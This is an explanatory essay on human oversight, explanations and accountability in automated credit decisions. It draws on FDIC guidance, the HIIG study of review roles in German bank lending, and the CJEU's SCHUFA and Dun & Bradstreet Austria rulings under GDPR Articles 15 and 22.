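# Human oversight, explanations and responsibility in automated credit decisions

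## How a credit decision is automated and what it means to answer for it

An automated credit decision is a decision to grant, refuse or price a loan in which a statistical model does some or all of the assessment that a loan officer once did by hand. The model condenses what the lender knows about an applicant into a credit score, a number that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The lender then applies its own rules to the score to approve the application, refuse it or refer it to an employee. Scoring is fast, cheap and usually more reliable than unaided judgement, but it also allows a lender to refuse an applicant before any person has considered the application. Lawmakers and supervisors in Europe and the United States therefore expect people to oversee the models and answer for the results.

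Explanations are supposed to make this possible. In this field, an explanation is a statement of why a model gave a given output, addressed to a particular reader, who may be the applicant, an employee of the lender or a public supervisor. The hope is that someone who can see the reasons for a decision can correct it, and can therefore fairly be asked to defend it.

### From application to score

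When someone applies for a credit card, a front-desk adviser or a web form collects details such as their income, employer and how long they have lived at their address. The lender then buys the applicant's record from a credit agency, a company that gathers payment histories from many lenders. The three main agencies in the United States are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion.

The next step is easiest to follow in an older type of model, the points-based scorecard. *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter in a manual for bank examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), an American bank supervisor, describes how a developer builds one. The developer, who works for the lender or a scoring company, starts from past applications, normally at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Someone has to decide what counts as "bad"; a payment 90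 days late is a common marker. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have behaved, so the developer has to infer it. The developer then keeps the few characteristics, out of what may be hundreds, that best separate good accounts from bad ones, and assigns points to each possible answer.

Suppose the finished scorecard starts everyone at 450 points. Our applicant gets 20 points for her use of existing credit, 30 for the length of her credit history and 80 for her payment record:

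450 + 20 + 30 + 80 = 580

Before the lender uses the scorecard, a validator who had no part in designing it tests whether it works, for example by scoring accounts that the developer held back and checking whether low scorers defaulted more often. Testing continues once the scorecard is in use, because a score mostly ranks people and the default rate at a given score can change. The FDIC gives the example of a lender that expects one bad account in twenty at a certain score, based on an agency chart, but finds five in twenty among its own accounts. The bank's management is responsible for validation. This is harder when the bank has bought its model, because vendors sometimes refuse to share the formulas and supply a third party's validation report instead.

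The data can be wrong even when the scorecard is sound. Some banks have not reported their customers' credit limits to the agencies. A scoring model may then use a customer's highest past balance as her limit, which lowers her score by making her look as if she uses nearly all her available credit. Suppose this happened to our applicant, and she earned 20 points for her use of credit when the true limit would have earned her 60. With the true limit on file, her score would have been 620.

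### From score to decision

The lender in the example approves applicants who score 620 or more, refuses those who score below 560 and refers everyone in between. These two scores are its cutoffs, the points at which the decision changes. The applicant scored 580 and so goes to a reviewer, an employee who examines the model's output in a single case and can change the outcome.

Senior managers set the cutoffs on commercial grounds. Lowering a cutoff brings in more customers and more bad debts, and managers choose the balance they prefer. A lender willing to take more risk might approve everyone who scores 580 or above, and the same applicant with the same points would get her card. Her outcome therefore depends on a developer's scorecard and a manager's cutoff, and the reviewer doesn't normally control either of them.

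Suppose the reviewer asks for a statement from her other bank, sees the missing credit limit and approves the card. A decision that departs from the model's recommendation is called an override. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), a companion chapter, distinguishes low-side overrides, in which the lender accepts someone who failed the system's criteria, from high-side overrides, in which it declines someone who passed. It also sorts overrides by motive. The reviewer may have information that the score left out, as in this case; the lender may have a special policy for certain applications; or the reviewer may trust his own judgement over the model's. The approval at 580 counts as an override if the file arrived with a recommendation to refuse, or if the lender treats everything short of automatic approval as a fail. Otherwise, the rules passed the case on undecided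 and there was no recommendation to depart from. Because lenders may record such cases differently, their override rates may measure different things.

The FDIC, a US bank supervisor, warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cutoff, and that overrides can undermine later attempts to validate the model. This concern is reasonable given the need to keep banks solvent, but it is hard to reconcile with treating the reviewer as a safeguard. If a reviewer never overrides the model, the model may be excellent or the reviewer may not be checking its decisions, and the override rate alone cannot show which.

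### In the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for the reviewer's position come from engineering. A human is "in the loop" if they must act before each decision takes effect, and "on the loop" if the system decides while they monitor it and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sharpen the distinction by asking what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop, as a gate, if no decision is then made, and on the loop, as at most a switch, if the decision goes ahead anyway.

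By this test, a single lender uses both arrangements. An application that scores 580 waits until the reviewer acts, so he is in the loop. At 640 or 540, the letter goes out without him, and a colleague who watches the automatic decisions and can stop one before it takes effect is on the loop. A lender that advertises a human in the loop may have one only for scores from 560 to 619.

Baum and Laux count periodic log review and setting limits in advance as slower forms of on-the-loop control. A manager who reads the monthly override report and then moves a cutoff is exercising this kind of control. Her change may improve the treatment of next month's applicants, but it does not help the person the system refused last week with a score of 540.

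Baum and Laux argue that being in the loop is not the same as oversight. An employee who has to click "approve" on every file and does so without thinking is a necessary part of the process but oversees nothing, while a well-prepared monitor outside it may catch more. Their point seems right, and it applies with some force to lending, where a reviewer may see a long queue of similar files. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) comes close to ranking the loop positions by safety. It assigns in-the-loop control to high- and medium-risk systems and on-the-loop control to low-risk ones, with a "human in command" holding ultimate authority over the system. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticizes the word "loop" itself, arguing that a real loop exists only where people's corrections feed back into the model's training, and that such loops were never designed for oversight.

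The reviewer is only one of the people who oversee a scoring system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects single outputs. In the systemic layer, developers watch aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. In a bank, these layers correspond roughly to the reviewer, the developers and validators, and the compliance department. Some faults are visible from only one layer. For example, a reviewer who handles one file at a time could hardly notice that the scorecard gives one group of customers systematically lower scores than their repayment record warrants.

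### Kinds of explanation and their readers

Two kinds of explanation recur in credit. The first, feature attribution, gives each input a share of the output, so that a baseline plus all the shares adds up to the score. On a scorecard, the shares can be read from the table of points. For our applicant, the baseline is 450 and the shares are 20, 30 and 80. Newer models let inputs interact, so they have no such table. LIME, one of the standard methods, fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around the applicant. Shapley methods average how much each input moves the output over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. In every case the shares depend on the baseline. Our applicant's payment record earned her 80 points relative to the starting score, but put her 40 points behind someone who earned 120 for theirs. American lenders face a similar choice of baseline when they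 have to state reasons for a refusal.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. If the applicant had received 40 more points for her payment record, she would have reached 620 and passed without review. Forty more points for use of credit, or 20 more for each, would have had the same effect, so the lender has to choose which of these to tell her. Some true counterfactuals are useless to her, such as one that requires a longer credit history, which she can get only by waiting. But a counterfactual about the outcome, unlike an attribution of the score, depends on the cutoff, so it reveals something about the manager's choice as well as the developer's.

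Different readers need different things from an explanation. The applicant needs something she can dispute or act on. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, draw on earlier legal scholarship for the point that an accurate attribution is not a meaningful explanation if its recipient cannot use it to contest, correct or object. The reviewer has the rest of the file and needs to know which entries produced the points so that he can check them. "Use of credit: 20" helps him little unless it leads him to the balance and the limit behind it. A validator cares less about any one applicant than about whether the attributions make sense across thousands of applicants and stay stable over time. The supervisor mostly wants documentation of the model, its aggregate results and a record of how the bank governed it.

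Evidence that an explanation works for one reader does not show that it works for another. *CredWise* (2026) describes a credit-risk system that ranks the inputs by a Shapley method, adds relevant policy and financial analysis, and gives the results to a person who makes the lending decision. In its tests, the rankings stayed very similar from one period to the next, which should reassure a validator. However, the reported results concern the model and its software, so they do not show whether the people making lending decisions use the rankings.

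### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

"Answering for" a decision can mean at least three things, and much of the confusion about human oversight comes from sliding between them.

Accountability is the duty of a named person or body to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which treats accountability as a relation between an actor, who must explain, and a forum, which judges. The consequences can be as formal as a fine or as informal as bad publicity. Bovens wrote about European public institutions, but his actor can be an individual or an organisation, so the scheme fits a bank reasonably well. The reviewer answers to the head of the credit department, and the bank answers to its supervisor and to the courts.

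Bovens deliberately defines accountability narrowly. He holds that transparency is not enough for accountability, because publishing information does not necessarily bring it to a particular person or body that will scrutinise it. A letter that gives an applicant the reasons for a refusal is only transparency by itself. It becomes part of an accountability relation when she can take it to an ombudsman or a court that can question the bank and act on its answers.

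A forum then has to work out whom to question. The credit agency, the developer, the validator, the manager who set the cutoffs and the reviewer have all contributed to the decision on our applicant. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways to deal with it. The forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account. It can start with the person at the top, who then calls subordinates to account internally. It can pick any member to answer for the collective, which he thinks is rarely fair. Or it can judge each individual by his or her actual contribution, which he considers morally the most adequate approach. This last approach requires knowing who did what, which an explanation of the score, such as "450 plus 20, 30 and 80", does not show.

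Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or credit. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) state a common view that a person is responsible for something if she had the power to affect it, knew enough about her situation, and was in control of her own actions. Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair a wrong decision, or to accept a penalty for it. It varies by jurisdiction and can fall on a company even if no one has established which employee was at fault.

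The missing credit limit shows how the three can differ. If the reviewer had refused the card without asking for the bank statement, his manager could still require him to justify the refusal, so he would be accountable. But on the view that Sterz and colleagues set out, he would hardly be to blame if nothing on his screen suggested that the limit was missing and he had no practical way to find out. Neither his accountability nor his blame would settle whether the applicant could recover anything, or from whom, because that depends on statute and contract.

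### The reasoning behind the arrangement

With these distinctions in place, the case for giving reviewers explanations can be written out as a short argument:

1. The explanation shows the reviewer the grounds of the model's output.
2. Knowing the grounds, the reviewer can judge whether they support the outcome in this case.
3. Having judged, the reviewer can change the outcome.
4. Someone who knew the grounds and could have changed the outcome can therefore be asked to justify it.

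Each step needs something that the one before does not provide. An explanation can be faithful to the model without helping the reviewer understand the applicant. "Use of credit: 20" correctly describes how the scorecard treated a defective record, but it does not show that the record is defective. To reach the second step, the reviewer needs other evidence and enough knowledge of lending to see what is odd. The third step depends on the authority and time the lender gives the reviewer. The fourth requires a forum, because a reviewer whom nobody ever questions is not accountable in Bovens's sense, however well he understands the file.

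Another weakness of the fourth step is that an organisation can take it without the other three. A bank can name an employee to answer for a decision that he could neither understand nor change. Gaube and colleagues describe this as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they lack the power to prevent. Kandikatla and Radeljić use the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the related danger that the person nearest to an opaque system takes the blame when it fails. Philosophers disagree about whether a good explanation is enough to make that person deserve the blame.

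What is needed, then, is a test of whether a reviewer is really in a position to oversee. Sterz and colleagues begin from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk, and ask what must be true of a person who can reliably reduce it. They arrive at four conditions:

- **Power to change the outcome.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. An override button that the lender's procedures routinely disregard does not count.
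- **Access to the relevant facts.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would avert it. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can defeat this condition, and so can work so dull that nobody could keep their attention on it.
- **Intentions that fit the role.** The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake, and has no conflicting aim that wins out.

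The first three are also their conditions for moral responsibility, so in their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. This makes the test somewhat vague, as its proponents acknowledge, but it is still specific enough to show where a given arrangement is weak, unlike a bare requirement of "human involvement".

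The test also implies a limit on what explanations can achieve. Sterz and colleagues list the features of systems, people and workplaces that help or hinder each condition, and they credit measures that make a system more understandable with improving only one, access to the relevant facts. The other three depend chiefly on the reviewer's authority, workload, training and incentives. There is some evidence that people notice whether they have a real choice. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and felt a weaker causal link to a crash, than participants who had one. These findings describe how people felt in a task far removed from lending, and they do not establish who was in fact responsible.

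Holding reviewers accountable can make their oversight better or worse. Employees who expect to justify their decisions may read the file more carefully. But Sterz and colleagues point out that employees who must file a report each time they override the system may accept a decision they believe is wrong if they doubt they could defend the override. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to document their reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the agreements. Reviewers could then no longer avoid explaining themselves by agreeing with the system, but this would slow down a process that the lender automated for speed.

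## Who reviews what in German bank lending

Researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin have studied how German lenders divide the work of reviewing credit decisions. They found that the role of the human in the loop is split among several people, each with part of the knowledge or part of the authority. The adviser who talks to the applicant can rarely change the result. The risk analyst can change it but normally receives only the doubtful cases. A credit agency outside the bank supplies a score that influences the decision, but the agency does not decide on the loan.

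### The study and its evidence

*Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) draws on 13 interviews with 19 experts and on two round tables, held at the start and end of the project. Ten of the experts worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management and customer advice to auditing and IT. The other nine came from outside, including consumer organisations, debt counselling, research, the law and SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The fieldwork ran from May to September 2024, according to HIIG's project page, *Human in the Loop?*. It covered consumer loans of up to about one million euros, a common threshold above which banks involve more people.

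The team used the interviews to build a model of who passes what to whom in the lending process, then looked for factors that affect the people involved. *Crediting Humans*, an English account by Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), reports that the team assigned 694 codes to transcript passages and used each round of material to correct the model.

Interviews can show that a practice exists, but they provide little evidence of how common it is. The interviewees described their own work, and the team did not check their accounts against loan files or override rates. Four of the 19 worked for HypoVereinsbank, and every quotation from a customer adviser comes from one employee there, who serves business customers. The list of interviewees includes no savings bank or cooperative bank, although these serve a large share of German households. Züger and colleagues acknowledge that they saw a small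 part of a complex reality and that other lenders may work differently.

### Green, yellow and red

An applicant requests a loan online or at a branch. The bank's system combines internal data, such as income, spending and account history, with a score from a credit agency, usually SCHUFA. It then applies rules that the bank's management has set and its IT staff have programmed, and displays the result as a traffic light.

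| Signal | What normally happens | Who can depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The bank approves the loan | In practice, hardly anyone at the front desk |
| Yellow | The adviser passes the case to a risk analyst and may add a non-binding recommendation | The analyst, who decides |
| Red | The bank refuses the loan | Someone at a higher level, but only if the adviser spots an exception or the customer insists |

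For the lender in the earlier example, yellow would be the band between the cutoffs of 560 and 620. The analyst who receives a yellow case sees the automated rating and everything else the bank knows about the applicant, and can approve despite a poor rating or refuse despite a good one. Interviewees said an analyst usually decides one or two cases a day, which leaves time to check whether the information is plausible.

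Humans decide yellow cases, but the adviser has practically no discretion in green and red ones. A credit-risk expert quoted in HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) was therefore right only about yellow cases in insisting that "at the end of the day, it's humans who make the decision". The study gives no figures for how many applications receive each colour. But an analyst who decides two cases a day handles fewer than 500 a year, so either yellow is uncommon or banks reserve their analysts for larger loans.

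Some consumer loans involve even less review. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ (2026) interviewed experts from cooperative banks, consumer organisations and loan brokers for *Automatisierte Kreditberatung für Privatkund:innen*. (Damar-Blanken was also interviewed for the HIIG study, so the two are not fully independent.) They report that many local banks sell consumer loans on behalf of a partner bank. The local adviser enters the customer's details into the partner's software, and the process then runs automatically through to the credit decision. The local bank has no influence on the software. Many customers prefer these loans because they get an answer immediately, whereas a decision from another cooperative bank can take up to a week.

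### What the adviser sees, and the parental-leave case

Advisers can look up the credit score and other data behind the colour, but the system does not display them unprompted, and interviewees said that advisers seldom look. Advisers contribute mainly before the colour appears, by helping applicants fill in the form, because input errors often hinder applications. Online forms often have no free-text field, so a customer who applies alone may have nowhere to explain an unusual situation. Züger and colleagues suggest that such applicants become humans in the loop themselves. This is a very loose use of the term, since the applicant can correct the inputs but has no say over the outcome.

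An adviser can also recognise that a case does not fit the form and, in exceptional cases, start a manual process. The HypoVereinsbank adviser recalled parents on parental leave who wanted a mortgage. He would never have expected the bank to finance them, but a caseworker found their situation understandable and told him to process the application by hand. In another case, a man had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The system's rules treated him as having no income, although the payment would comfortably cover the gap.

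Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and propose adding it to an existing list of the roles that people play in automated decisions. With a yellow light, the system refers the case because its rules give no clear answer, whereas the parents got their mortgage because a person noticed something the rules left out and had the authority to act on it. The adviser had neither expected the exception nor been able to grant it. With a different caseworker, the parents might have been refused.

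Discretion can also hurt applicants. The same adviser described colleagues in the credit department who turned down a business customer because another firm in the same sector had once defaulted. A finance researcher had heard a bank's representative say at a conference that the bank refuses even consumer loans that look good on paper if the employee has a bad gut feeling. That report is second-hand, but it illustrates how a human decision can be harder to explain than an automated one. Most of these examples concern mortgages or business customers, so they may overstate how much discretion remains in ordinary consumer lending.

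### What the people in the process do not know

Züger and colleagues found that no person or institution involved fully understood the process. Some employees did not know what kind of system they were using. The HypoVereinsbank adviser thought it was probably AI but was not sure. Managers said that the systems followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. Other interviewees relied on "gut feeling" or past experience to explain how the automated decisions came about. An adviser who overestimates the system may trust a red light even when he has good reason to question it.

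The bank's knowledge of the credit agency is also limited. HIIG criticises agencies such as SCHUFA and Creditreform for a lack of transparency, chiefly because applicants cannot tell what lies behind a decision. The study does not establish how much the agencies disclose to banks, but it does show why a bank would need to know. SCHUFA relies on the companies that supply its data to report correctly, since they depend on its scores themselves. It also uses plausibility checks and random samples, but errors still occur. A lawyer told the researchers that certain suppliers had faulty systems and that their entries were almost always deleted on request, yet he had never heard of SCHUFA taking a supplier's record of errors into account in its scoring. Such errors affect the score and therefore the colour on the adviser's screen. The EU's Court of Justice has treated the score itself as an automated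 decision where lenders draw strongly on it.

The finding about fixed rules matters because much of the concern about explaining credit decisions is about machine learning. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025), for example, is about AI-enhanced credit scoring. A complex model can be hard to explain even for its developers, but the systems in the HIIG study were opaque to staff because nobody had told them the rules. The reason for refusing the man with the severance payment would fit on one line, "no current income". He needed someone who could act on the fact that this was misleading, which a better method of explanation would not have provided.

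The finding concerns only the banks' own systems, and a fixed rule can still use an agency score that is hard to explain. It also dates from 2024, when interviewees already expected more automation, so some of these lenders may since have adopted machine learning. That would add a technical problem to their existing organisational one.

### How each role measures up

The four conditions of effective oversight (power, access to the facts, self-control and fitting intentions) show where each role is weak.

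The adviser falls short mainly on power. He can ask for a second look at a red case, but someone else decides whether the outcome changes. He may know the applicant's circumstances better than anyone else in the bank but know little about how the system arrived at its colour. Nothing in the interviews suggests a lack of self-control. His intentions may conflict, since he both works for the bank and advises the customer. A debt counsellor remembered a bank adviser who told an overindebted client to seek help with insolvency and admitted not really being allowed to say so.

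The analyst comes closest to meeting all four conditions, with the authority to decide, a full file and enough time to read it. But the analyst has the automated rating from the start, which may bias the review. Sterz and colleagues warn that a system's output can act as an anchor, making people notice the evidence that agrees with it, and they mention withholding the output until the reviewer has formed a view. The analyst may also not fully meet the condition on intentions. Lenders define a good decision as one that is profitable, unlikely to end in default and lawful. An analyst who shares this aim is well placed to protect the bank from bad loans, but has less reason to worry about a creditworthy applicant whom the bank turns away.

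The conditions apply to nobody at the credit agency. Its staff know how the score works and can correct the data, but they do not see the rest of the loan file or decide on the application. The people who understand the score therefore work for a different company from the people who decide on the loan.

### The applicants whom the system clearly refuses

Red cases get the least attention from anyone with authority, although these applicants lose the most. A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that analysts have limited time, and Sterz and colleagues list the preselection of cases as something that can help a reviewer. But preselection protects applicants only if it picks out the decisions that are likely to be wrong, and the yellow light marks cases where the rules give no clear result. The rules gave a clear but wrong result for the man with the severance payment, and no analyst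 would have seen his file unless someone had stepped in.

A bank is also unlikely to discover mistaken refusals later because, as Züger and colleagues point out, it can check for defaults only among the loans it has granted. If the rules wrongly treat some combination of characteristics as too risky, the bank will keep refusing people who have it and never collect the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

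Some applicants are turned down before they get a traffic-light result. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ report that some banks rule out customers with a negative agency entry or a low score. A consumer adviser told them of customers whose meeting at the bank ended once the score came back, though she could not say whether this was bank policy or the individual employee's habit.

This leaves the customer to ask for a second look, and a refusal is hard to challenge without knowing the reason for it. Lenders' practice on giving reasons varies widely, according to the HIIG interviews. New EU consumer credit rules, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, give applicants a right to request human intervention, but the applicant still has to start the process.

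Reviewing red cases more often would not necessarily lead to many more loans, because most clear refusals may well be correct. Debt counsellors in the study also complained that some lenders were too lax.

### What the researchers recommend

Züger and colleagues make five proposals:

- Germany should extend its General Equal Treatment Act to consumer credit, which would shift the burden of proof in discrimination cases and let anti-discrimination associations support applicants.
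- Lenders and credit agencies should explain their criteria in language that lay people can understand.
- Consumers should get better financial education, for instance through tools that simulate a score.
- Banks should train their staff in how the systems work, including systems that only follow fixed rules.
- Application forms should accommodate unusual circumstances, and a human contact should remain available.

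In the English paper, Züger and colleagues also suggest that someone oversee the entire process and keep everyone in it informed. This would address the lack of an overview if that person could get information from the credit agency as well as the bank.

Training and clearer criteria would improve the adviser's access to the facts but would not change his authority. The last proposal would do the most for people like the parents on leave, because it gives them a way to reach someone who can make an exception. None of the proposals would have an analyst routinely check a sample of red cases. This seems a significant omission, since such checks could find mistaken refusals without waiting for an adviser to notice or a customer to complain.

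## European court rulings on who decides and what must be explained

When a German bank rejects a loan applicant because of a credit agency's score, the bank and the agency may each blame the other. The bank cannot fully explain the score, and the agency did not refuse the loan. European data protection law gives people rights against automated decisions, so a court first has to settle which company made one.

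The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, has issued two main rulings on automated credit decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, it held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if lenders rely heavily enough on that score. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it set out what a company must explain about such a decision.

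### Articles 22 and 15 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. It places most of its duties on the "controller", the company or public body that decides why and how to use someone's data. A bank and a credit agency can both be controllers of data about the same applicant.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

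- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and a controller.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A controller that relies on a contract or consent for an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that a national law authorising such decisions must guarantee the same rights.

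The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, although the article is worded as a right. The lender in the earlier example, which automatically refuses everyone who scores below 560, therefore needs each refusal to fall under one of the article's exceptions, even if no applicant complains. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what Article 22 covers.

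Article 15(1)(h) requires a controller to tell a person, on request, whether it makes automated decisions of this kind about them. If it does, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences for that person. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the same information without being asked. Whether a company has made an automated decision of this kind therefore determines both whether it acted lawfully and how much the applicant can find out.

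If an employee takes a real part in a decision before it is made, Article 22 does not apply, because the decision is no longer solely automated. Lenders therefore have a reason to involve an employee at that stage even if he contributes little, since his presence might free them from both the prohibition and the special duty to explain. Article 22 does not specify how much he would have to do. Human intervention under the article's exceptions comes later, when an applicant objects to a decision that a system has already made.

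### The SCHUFA case

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

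OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, finding no proof that SCHUFA had broken the German rules on scoring. OQ appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. SCHUFA objected that the question served no purpose, since it had given OQ enough information and had already erased the score. The CJEU answered the question anyway in December 2023.

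For Article 22 to apply, there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The court found that SCHUFA's score could meet all three conditions.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU read the word broadly, partly because the preamble says a decision "may include a measure". On this reading, a probability that someone will meet their payment commitments can be a decision, although in ordinary language it would be a prediction.

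The CJEU readily found that the score was automated. SCHUFA's work is profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, and the Wiesbaden court had described the score as automated in its question. The finding has large consequences because the CJEU considered whether a machine had produced the score, not whether a machine had refused the loan. The score would still have counted as automated if a bank employee had looked at OQ's file.

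The bank's conduct is relevant only to the condition about effects, because a score doesn't affect an applicant until somebody uses it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The CJEU concluded that a score has a significant effect in its own right when the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

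The court supported this reading by considering what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would owe the applicant no information about the logic, because it would have decided nothing. The bank might owe her that information but generally would not have it. Companies could then escape the rules by dividing the work between them.

This argument is persuasive, and it fits the division of knowledge that Züger and colleagues later found between German banks and credit agencies. The court could perhaps have closed the gap instead by requiring banks to obtain the information from the agency and pass it on, but its solution has the advantage of placing the duty on the company that has the knowledge.

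### What the agency has to answer for

An agency may therefore calculate a score on which lenders draw strongly only if one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court thought that Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act was the only German provision that might authorise SCHUFA's scoring, but had serious doubts about it because it regulates the use of a score and not its calculation. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the provision was compatible with EU law, but noted that if it was not, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and in breach of Article 22.

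The ruling also changes whom the applicant can question. In Bovens's terms, the agency becomes an actor that must explain itself to forums, here the data protection authorities and the courts. SCHUFA had in effect told OQ to take the matter up with the lender, but an agency can no longer rely on that answer when its score largely determines the outcome.

However, the agency controls only part of the outcome. If our applicant's 580 points had come from an agency, it could explain the 20 points for her use of credit and correct the missing limit, but not tell her why the lender approves automatically at 620 and not at 580, because the lender's managers chose that cutoff. If she exercised a right to human intervention against the agency, she would therefore reach someone who may understand the score well but cannot grant her the card.

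The applicant may also have rights against the bank. The CJEU left open whether the lender's own refusal was an automated decision, but a refusal sent without any human involvement seems to be a clear case. A fully automated process may therefore involve two decisions under Article 22, the agency's and the bank's. The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive place further duties on those involved.

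### How much a bank employee has to decide

The CJEU did not define "draws strongly". It also referred to a score that plays a "determining role", which may be a stricter test. In the case before it, a low score almost always led to refusal, so the ruling offers little guidance on a lender that refuses, say, 70% of applicants with low scores, or one that weighs the score against income and account history.

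Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that some lenders treat a score as one factor among many, while others automatically refuse anyone below a threshold, in which case it is hard to say where the decision takes place. *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicted considerable uncertainty. It criticised the Hamburg data protection authority and others for extending the ruling to AI-based decisions in general without considering whether the output was only one factor and did not determine the decision.

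When an adviser in a German bank's traffic-light process sees a red light and has practically no discretion, his presence should not help the bank or the agency. A risk analyst who spends half a day on a yellow case and can approve it despite a poor rating probably does not draw strongly on the score. The harder case is an employee who has the authority to depart from the score but reads the file for five minutes and nearly always follows the score. The ruling does not settle whether five minutes is enough, whether he must have other evidence, or how often he must disagree with the score.

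The Wiesbaden court's finding was about frequency, but a count of how often analysts disagree with the score, like an override rate, could not distinguish a conscientious analyst who agrees with an accurate score from one who never opens the file. Evidence of what each analyst read and whether either could have decided differently would be more informative, but an applicant has no access to it.

The test is also awkward for agencies, because the same score can be an automated decision when one bank receives it and only information when another does. The agency calculates the score before it knows what the bank will do, so it must either find out how its customers use their scores or treat every score as if Article 22 applied. Treating every score that way would be safer for applicants, but the agency would need a valid exception for nearly its whole business.

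### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the refused phone contract

A case about a mobile phone contract for €10 a month settled much of what a company has to say about an automated decision. An operator refused to conclude or extend the contract with a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she was not creditworthy enough.

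CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken Article 15(1)(h), or at least had not adequately explained why it could not comply. The agency had sent CK a score and told her that it had "aggregated" certain sociodemographic data about her in an equivalent way. This did not let her understand how it had reached the score.

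That decision became final, but CK still got no further information. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused, saying the agency had already done enough. She challenged the refusal before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to decide what the agency must hand over.

The court appointed an expert, who proposed that the agency disclose at least the personal data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced for other people with the same rule, from six months before CK's score to six months after, so that CK could check the agency's answers.

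There was good reason for a check, because the information the agency had given CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the profile the operator relied on apparently showed that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. Even a clear explanation of the favourable score might have had nothing to do with why the operator refused her.

### Between a formula and a vague summary

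The CJEU first considered the word "meaningful". Some language versions of the GDPR suggest that the information must be useful and others that it must be important, while the English and German words can also mean that it must be intelligible. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the information, which is mainly to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. People who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot fully exercise either right.

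The court derived from this a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for the person concerned. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", according to the English version of the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

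An explanation can fail this standard by containing too much or too little. A complex formula or algorithm is not enough by itself, nor is a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible to the person receiving it. A general statement that the agency "aggregated" some data is also inadequate, because it does not show how the person's data led to the result. The complexity of a model does not excuse a company from explaining it, so an agency that chooses a model it can describe only by its formula creates a legal problem for itself.

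The ruling does not adopt the expert's list, although some items on it could be part of a good explanation. The applicant in the earlier example might understand a table of points. A lender could write, "You received 20 points for your use of credit, out of a possible 60, because our records show that you use almost all the credit available to you." This uses figures from the scorecard, but the applicant can understand it without mathematics. Such an explanation would be much harder to give for a model in which hundreds of inputs interact.

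### What a counterfactual can add

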